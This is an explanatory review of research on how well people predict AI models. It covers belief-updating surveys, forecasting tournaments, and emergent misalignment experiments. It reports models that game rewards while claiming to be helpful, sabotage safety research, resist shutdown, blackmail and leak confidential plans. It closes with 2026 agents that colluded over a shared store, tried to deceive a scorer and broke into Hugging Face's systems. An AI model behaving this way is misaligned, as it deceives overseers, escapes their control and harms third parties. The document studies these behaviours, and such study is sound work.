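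For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. To find more useful pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more pairs of that kind in the next stage. They then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model had answered x′ correctly was right 60 per cent of the time. People therefore generalise in a fairly predictable way, even if wrongly. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46 per cent on average) than after a right one (32 per cent).

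These regular habits can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of these three subjects. She works out that A can do only arithmetic, so she gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. Then she sees B solve a multivariable problem. A person who could do that could almost certainly do the rest, so she gives B all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 on single-variable calculus wrong.

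If a right answer is worth £1 to her and a wrong one costs her £c, she gains £100 from A and £(200 − 100c) from B. She is worse off with B whenever a mistake costs more than a right answer is worth, even though B can answer every question that A can. If she had known about the gap, she would not have given B the single-variable questions, and she would have gained £200.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight of them. The score for one question is

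y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief reaches α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50 per cent, and with α = 99 it is 99 per cent. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so that a perfect set of beliefs would score 1. The table gives the results for four of the models, with the threshold at the top of each column.

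| Model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at 50 and 90 per cent and worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

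The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the example of the two models suggests. At a threshold of 99 per cent, right answers hardly count, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. On those questions, people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of being right, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, about 61 per cent. The calculation used only 500 random pairs of questions, so chance may explain part of this small difference. The score is also divided by the highest possible average, which removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to foresee, but not that a cautious user would suffer more of them. No participant chose what to use GPT-4 for, and the calculation used BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs.

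In one example, after Llama-2 correctly worked out how much of any extra income people would spend, participants became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of footballers as they swapped positions in one question, but failed in another with almost the same wording.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey with models from 2025 or 2026. A new survey would need harder questions, because current models answer most of the old ones correctly. It could also test what people learn from long use. Participants in the original survey saw only one answer before revising each estimate, whereas a regular user may see hundreds.

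### Uneven abilities

People predict a model's abilities less accurately because those abilities don't go together as a person's do. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost always learned single-variable calculus first, but a language model may not have learned them in that order. Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do the "jagged frontier", a term from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants who had access to GPT-4. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

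An AI's uneven abilities mislead people only if they don't allow for the unevenness. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence against this. They also tended to overestimate how well the AI would do compared with themselves.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of language models on tasks that ranged from easy to hard for people, to see whether any were easy enough to trust the models with. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the researchers found no level of difficulty at which the larger, more heavily trained models made no mistakes, or at which people could be relied on to catch them. Earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong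 answers, which the people checking their work frequently missed. These results concern models from before 2025, and developers have since changed how they train models to admit uncertainty.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the problem persists because models lack some of the abilities that keep human performance consistent. A student who keeps putting off work may notice a bad mark and try harder, because she can monitor her own performance and change her approach. The paper claims that current models are weak at such monitoring and that people's intuitions about how AI generalises are therefore badly wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the paper accepts that developers may fix its example of failure in a later model. Such fixes only partly help forecasters, who have to relearn where a model fails each time its developer replaces it.

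The gap in AI performance between kinds of work may last longer than any particular failure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, while scores for software agents have risen steeply. A person who knows about this gap can predict that AI will do well at programming and poorly at housework without having to imagine what kind of mind would have those abilities.

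In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people mind when an AI's errors follow an unhuman pattern. They showed 577 people in the United States an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each person saw ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The researchers arranged for some participants to see failures on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complicated. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded.

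Participants offered 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Those who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams offered 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on complicated ones offered 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable and so lower people's offers.

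One explanation is that people could see the pattern in either case. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well a tool's abilities match a user's expectations and how clearly the user can see those abilities. Unlike a person, a calculator does arithmetic superbly and cannot hold a conversation, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it does. If this explanation is right, people can cope with strange abilities once the pattern is easy to learn. The experiment doesn't show how often they would learn a real model's pattern, which may have no rule as simple as "fails on small diagrams". It also measured only what people would pay, and they could have offered the same amount for different reasons.

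### Predicting what a model will choose

Many decisions have no right answer, so predicting them requires knowing a system's preferences rather than its abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) studied choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and games of strategy. Participants first chose for themselves, then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their predictions were close to its average choice.

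In every problem, the participants' average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Each person's predictions also leaned towards her own choices. He and colleagues describe these two errors with one formula. Let a be the person's own choice, A the average human choice and B the difference between the AI's choice and A. Then she expects the AI to choose

ρa + (1 − ρ)A + rB

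where ρ measures how far she projects her own tastes onto the AI, and r measures how much of its difference from people she anticipates. Someone who predicted perfectly would have ρ = 0 and r = 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people invest $50 out of $100 in a risky asset on average, and the AI invests $90. If ρ is 0.3 and r is 0.25, a woman who would invest $70 herself expects the AI to invest 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 + 0.25 × 40 = $66. A more cautious man who would invest $30 expects it to invest $54. Their predictions for the same system differ by $12 because their own tastes differ, and both are far below the $90 it invests.

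Errors like these can lead people to delegate too much. Suppose a user's loss grows with the square of the distance between the AI's choice and her ideal one, and the AI's differences from people average out to zero over many problems. With the same invented values, she expects only r² = 1/16 of the loss that those differences will cause, and only (1 − ρ)² = 0.49 of the loss from the AI's ignorance of how her tastes differ from the average. He and colleagues show that bringing an AI's choices closer to people's can even leave such users worse off, because they may respond by delegating decisions they should have kept.

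If people predict GPT-4o by imagining what they would do in its place, as the simulation account proposes, we would expect them to project their own choices onto it, as they did. People asked to predict other participants instead projected their own choices about as strongly, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. This is some of the most direct evidence that untrained people predict AI less well than they predict one another. It fits the view that they use the same method for both and that it works better on people.

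A participant who had seen a list of GPT-4o's past choices could have predicted many of its choices without simulating anything, so the results don't show that nobody could understand them. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate, but ordinary use seldom gives people such a list. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write letters learns little about how it would divide money between strangers.

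People don't always expect AI to behave as they do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player game in which each player chooses a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share the prize. Since the average cannot exceed 100, the target cannot exceed 67. If everyone therefore stays below 67, the target cannot exceed about 44, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. People usually stop after a few steps.

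The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, 6 said the models could reason their way to zero, while 4 expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Practice may explain some of the change, because the students always played several versions of the game against one another before they played against the models. When the researchers left out the session in which students had played this version first, the difference in the average number was no longer statistically clear.

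Both models chose 50. Claude's stated reason was that 50 was a balance between extremes, while ChatGPT wrongly called the situation a "centipede game". The students who chose zero had badly misjudged their opponents, yet they would still have won. Against two opponents who choose 50, any number below 50 wins, since the target is never more than about 33. The students' mistake would have shown up in a game where it made them lose, much as the mistake about Clever Hans showed up only when he couldn't see the questioner. The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so their choices are weak evidence about current models. But the students' expectations still show that people can overestimate an AI's rationality as well as its likeness to themselves.

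### Whether a model's explanations help

A language model can give reasons for its answers. To test whether those reasons help people predict its behavior, researchers show people a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then ask them to predict its answer to a related question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader should then expect the model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not it was correct about dolphins.

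Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They were asked to predict GPT-4's answer, not give their own.

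Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they were given explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, on a task where guessing would get half the answers right. They did worst when the follow-up changed an assumption behind the first question, for example by replacing a king with a president. They answered 36 per cent of these questions correctly without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both worse than guessing.

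The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up question. When the two questions were nearly the same, many people had already predicted correctly by assuming that the model would repeat its answer. Explanations sometimes misled people. One participant read that the model had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that it would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but with so few participants, a gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

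In the same kind of test, language models acting as observers gained much more from explanations than people did. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions that people also answered, the model observer's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so experiments with model observers are a poor substitute for experiments with people.

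This matters because much of the work on newer systems uses language models as observers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from frontier models, the most capable available, helped an observer predict those models across seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined the mistakes and unusual behaviour of two Qwen models on open-ended requests, where an explanation would be most useful. The five observers, language models ranging from a small one to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, predicted the Qwen models no better with the Qwen models' explanations than without them. After researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific accounts of what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

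### Feeling able to predict

In Hong and Roth's experiment, confidence rose much faster than accuracy. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2025 study of people's confidence in a language model's answers. They compared this with the model's own confidence, which they estimated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about its likely mistakes that its usual explanations left out.

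*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) measured people's feeling that they could predict a system separately from their ability to do so. To measure the feeling, the researchers developed a questionnaire in which people rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 200 people used a program that judged whether sentences were positive or negative in tone, and they predicted its judgements. The program was much simpler than a chatbot, so the researchers could control exactly how random it was.

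Adding randomness to how the program rated individual words made people's predictions worse, but they felt just as able to predict it. When the program highlighted important words in colour, people felt better able to predict it than when it showed the same information in a bar chart, but their predictions were no more accurate. Across all participants, the correlation between how able people felt to predict the program and how accurately they predicted it was only 0.05. After Schuff and colleagues allowed for other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse.

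Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants failed to notice the randomness because they had their own opinions about the sentences. People can easily tell that "a dull, lifeless film" is negative, and they may mistake this for knowing what the program will do. In another of their experiments, people predicted how a program would sort shapes in an invented task. They had no opinion of their own about the answers, and their ratings did reflect differences in how predictable the program was. People's tendency to project their own choices onto GPT-4o may have a similar cause. If so, people may be most overconfident about AI in the subjects they know best, because their own answers come to mind most easily there.

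Some critics blame the way people write about AI for such misunderstandings. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-sounding descriptions change readers' views. They gave people in the United States articles about language models or recommendation systems (programs that suggest films and products). In one version of a passage, readers read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other version used "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, and who is responsible when it causes harm.

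The wording made little or no difference to the answers of the 718 people who read these articles. Another 97 people became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI, so a single sitting was long enough to change some opinions. The articles' claims apparently mattered more than whether they described AI in human terms.

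Hou and colleagues measured readers' opinions about AI, but readers whose opinions stayed the same might still have become better or worse at predicting what it will do. They also leave open whether human-sounding language has a larger effect over months or years. Someone who regularly uses a chatbot reads far more of its fluent replies than articles about how it works, and those replies usually refer to the chatbot as "I".

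## How researchers' forecasts of AI behaviour have turned out

People who build and study AI know much more about it than the participants in those experiments did, and some have recorded their forecasts. A forecast can be about capability, which is how well a system will do something, such as how many of a set of programming problems it will solve. It can also be about conduct, which is what the system will choose to do when it has several options. The argument about unfamiliar minds is mainly about conduct, but most of the forecasts that have been scored are about capability.

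### Emergent misalignment

The best-documented failure to predict a model's behaviour comes from experiments on insecure code, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues first described in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without warning the user. The user has not asked for a flaw and seems to know little about programming.

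GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so more than 80 per cent of the time, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). On a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with the helpful and harmless character its developers intended. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

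Before publishing their findings on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues checked whether other researchers could have predicted them. Researchers who did not know the results read a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to Evans's description of the survey, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans adds that he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect. His own group had been studying how well language models understand their inner workings, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

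Evans calls this "a little survey". Its questions were about surprise instead of probabilities, so nobody can score the answers as they would a weather forecast. The survey is still valuable because people misremember what they expected. After the results came out, a number of people on Twitter said they had expected them, and *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were wrong about their own earlier views. One reasoned that the researchers had trained the model to undermine human interests in one area, so it would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by citing the survey.

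The commenter was reasoning about the model as he might about a person. An employee who secretly plants flaws in clients' software is probably dishonest in other ways too. Researchers had reason to expect otherwise because they knew that neural networks can learn a narrow habit without changing in other ways. That knowledge may have misled them. Nobody appears to have shown the same list to people outside the field, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

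Evans's tentative explanation resembles the persona account of Marks and his co-authors. He suggests that the change is so broad because human writing contains many thoroughly bad characters but hardly any who are malicious only when writing Python code, so training can more easily produce the thoroughly bad kind. He doesn't think this explains everything. Weaker models showed much less of the effect, perhaps because they didn't understand what was wrong with the code. Repeating the same training produced models that were misaligned to different degrees, and a single model could answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

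The explanation that training picks out a character has had some success with later experiments. If it is right, harmless facts might be enough to pick out a bad character. Evans's group trained a model on about 90 facts about Hitler's life and tastes, such as the music he liked, none of which identifies him by itself. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training examples contained no politics. Evans admits that the group adjusted the set-up to make this work, so it was not a clean test of a prediction. The group found another example by accident. A model trained to give birds their obsolete 19th-century names began to answer as if it were living in that century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. This happened with only some models, and Evans says the group is still trying to find out why.

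In another experiment, researchers gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might be associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then preferred owls about 60 per cent of the time. The effect was strong only when both models came from the same original model. It did not appear when one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model, so the numbers apparently contained no message about owls that another reader could find. Thinking of the model as a person would not have helped predict that the preference would spread. As Evans told 80,000 Hours, a person who developed a passion for owls would not start choosing different numbers.

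### Predictions made before the systems existed

Theorists had more success in predicting that AI systems would protect themselves and game their rewards. Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The idea was controversial by 2015, when Muehlhauser listed exchanges about such goals with critics including the AI researcher Oren Etzioni in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also infer that future systems will seek power and self-preservation.

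One prediction was that a system trained with rewards would look for ways to earn them without doing the task. Researchers at Anthropic tested this with a Claude model and a training process close to the one they normally use. They gave it many programming tasks, some with loopholes that let it score well without doing all the work. The model learned to use the loopholes, as predicted. It then began to behave badly in ways that had nothing to do with programming, which Betley's work had given reason to expect. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers had it help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. The researchers had included the loopholes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often loopholes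 would occur in ordinary training.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down, and some sometimes resisted. Critics argued that the models might have misunderstood ambiguous instructions. According to a Guardian report quoted by Slashdot, Palisade tried to remove the ambiguity and concluded that ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation". Models were more likely to resist when told they would never run again after a shutdown. Palisade suggested that a drive to survive or the last stages of training might be responsible, but it had no robust explanation.

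In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models that faced replacement at a fictional company sometimes used blackmail. LawAI describes a variation in which the model faced no threat. It was instructed to promote a cause such as American industrial competitiveness, but its employer had since adopted a conflicting policy, and an apparent competitor asked it for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be punished or replaced for refusing, and that leaking the plans would not improve its position. Some models still leaked them. Loyalty to the original goal can explain this, but self-preservation can't.

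These results match the theory only broadly. The theorists named behaviours that later appeared, which is impressive given that nobody had yet built the systems, but they did not say how often the behaviours would appear or in which systems. They also had in mind an agent that would pursue one goal consistently and hide it if necessary. Today's models sometimes resist and sometimes comply, and they often write down their plan to deceive where a researcher can read it.

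### Whether the tests elicit familiar stories

The behaviour might also have a different cause from the one the theorists proposed. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive and manipulating people reveal more about people than about language models. She begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told. In it, GPT-4 cannot solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hires a human to solve one and claims to have a vision impairment when the human becomes suspicious. Gefter compares Harari's version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment, and calls his version "wildly misleading".

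Her criticism also applies to the blackmail tests. Language models learn from human text, which contains many stories in which a computer turns against the people who want to switch it off. A researcher who tells a model that it is about to be replaced, and gives it a way to blackmail somebody, has set up such a story, and the model may just be continuing it.

Anthropic largely agrees about its own model, which it says "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", as quoted in IFLScience's *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil*. The model was slightly more likely to attempt blackmail when given a name such as Alex. The researchers suspected that a fictional name made it set aside its safety training and act as a character in a drama.

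This result favours the story explanation, though the effect was small. If a model resisted replacement because survival serves almost any goal, its name should make no difference. Palisade's finding about never running again fits both explanations, because a permanent shutdown damages an agent's goal more than a temporary one and also makes a more dramatic scene. The leaked plans are just as ambiguous, because fiction also includes employees who betray a company for a cause.

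One reply to the objection is that if a model can send email and blackmails someone, the victim is no better off because the model learned the part from novels. Another is that the Claude model became misaligned while solving programming problems, without any plot about an AI in danger, and went on to sabotage real code. This second reply only partly succeeds, since Evans also explains this kind of misalignment by the characters in human writing. Stories could be the source of the behaviour even when the test doesn't resemble one.

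The objection therefore weakens these tests as evidence that intelligent agents in general seek to survive, but not much as evidence of what language models do. If it is right, it would also make the models less alien, because anyone who had read enough science fiction could have predicted the blackmail. It also makes the tests a poor guide to how often models behave this way during ordinary work, for which the incidents of 2026 are better evidence.

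### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of capability are easier to check, because a test produces a score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in subjects such as AI and biology and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). The institute has now scored 38 of the 172 questions.

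Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would perform. Specialists had put the chance of language models scoring as high as they did at 21 per cent on a test of mathematics, 25 per cent on one of academic knowledge and 44 per cent on one of reading comprehension. Superforecasters had put it at 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

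Across all subjects, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did no better than extending the trend.

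The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a standing panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

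The miss is less dramatic than it looks, because the score came from a single quarter's problems. The set changes, and later scores may be lower. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. Still, the forecast for 2030 came true almost five years early.

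In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80 per cent time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The groups differed much more about when the horizon would reach eight hours, with median forecasts of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

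People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the predictions of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
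| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

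Some of these forecasts were easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 soon raised several of the starting scores, including the one on FrontierMath to 24 per cent. The forecasters who expected very powerful AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. All of them found AI's effects on the world harder to predict than test scores. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. One specialist's entry in the same survey, described on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. According to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the specialist's forecast of METR's time horizon for 2026 was already clearly too low by early March.

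The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might take over programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. More detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole, but it gives people more predictions to check.

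In 2026, the AI Futures Project twice graded its own AI 2027 scenario by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed it had predicted. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later update puts it at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, but leaves out some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow. The result also depends on which version of the forecast is used. Measured against METR's time horizons, progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of the group's model but only 66 per cent as fast as the curve in its original graph, which contained an error.

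They consider the scenario's section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very accurate, and its section on the middle of the year less so. China has apparently not merged its AI projects under state direction, and the public is much less concerned about AI than the scenario predicted. Over the course of 2025, they came to think powerful AI was further off. Then, within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

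*AI 2027* also forecast how AI would behave. By late 2025, its fictional leading model would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear, and in a few rigged demonstrations it would hide evidence that it had failed at a task. It also predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. The AI Futures Project names one possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode, but users had partly prompted it. Nobody can put a percentage on predictions like these, and "often" and "a few" are vague enough that many different outcomes would count as correct.

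### Unfamiliar minds or ordinary uncertainty

The errors about capability resemble those people make about any new technology. In the 2022 tournament, the same participants were far too optimistic about green energy. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while specialists had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. Neither forecast required understanding a non-human mind. Some of the worst errors about AI were also errors about people, such as how much customers would pay for it or whether voters would worry about it.

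Test scores are relatively easy to forecast a year ahead because researchers measure them repeatedly, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. Forecasters seldom have such a trend for behaviour. Before 2025 nobody had a record of how far the effects of narrow training spread, so the researchers in Evans's survey had little evidence on which to base a forecast. Part of their surprise came from the newness of the result, and that part did not last. By April 2025, Evans (2025) had reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in models that reason before answering.

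Lack of information explains less of this failure than it did in the Fragile Families study, since Betley and colleagues had chosen every example in the extra training. But they and the people they surveyed lacked a theory of how the model would generalise from those examples, and here the unfamiliarity of the system seems to matter. The owl experiment is the clearest case, because no one would have predicted the result from knowledge of people or a careful reading of the numbers.

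The older theories succeeded where the surveyed researchers failed partly because they dealt with what training rewards. Someone who knows that using a loophole is rewarded can predict that training will tend to favour it, whatever kind of system is being trained. They can't predict from this what else the system will learn, or when it will show it. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the fish and seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Someone who had seen only its answers to questions unrelated to the sea would have had no reason to expect this.

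## Explaining what AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. They left detailed records of their actions and written reasoning, so investigators could start from a surprising outcome and look for its causes, roughly as Lundberg and colleagues did when they interviewed families.

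### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible by accident, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers put the share of such tasks at 30 to 40 per cent. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

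Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack reached the company's production systems on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Around 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

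Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what each agent did, and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The agents spent days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI was running no such check.

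An observer who knew the real scoring rule and took Dennett's intentional stance would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop. To predict what they did instead, she would also have needed to know what they had read and what they had wrongly concluded from it.

### How the investigators inferred a motive

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of words or parts of words long, far more than three people could read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts.

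To find out why agents joined the attack, AI analysts examined the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and labeled every motive each one expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
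| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

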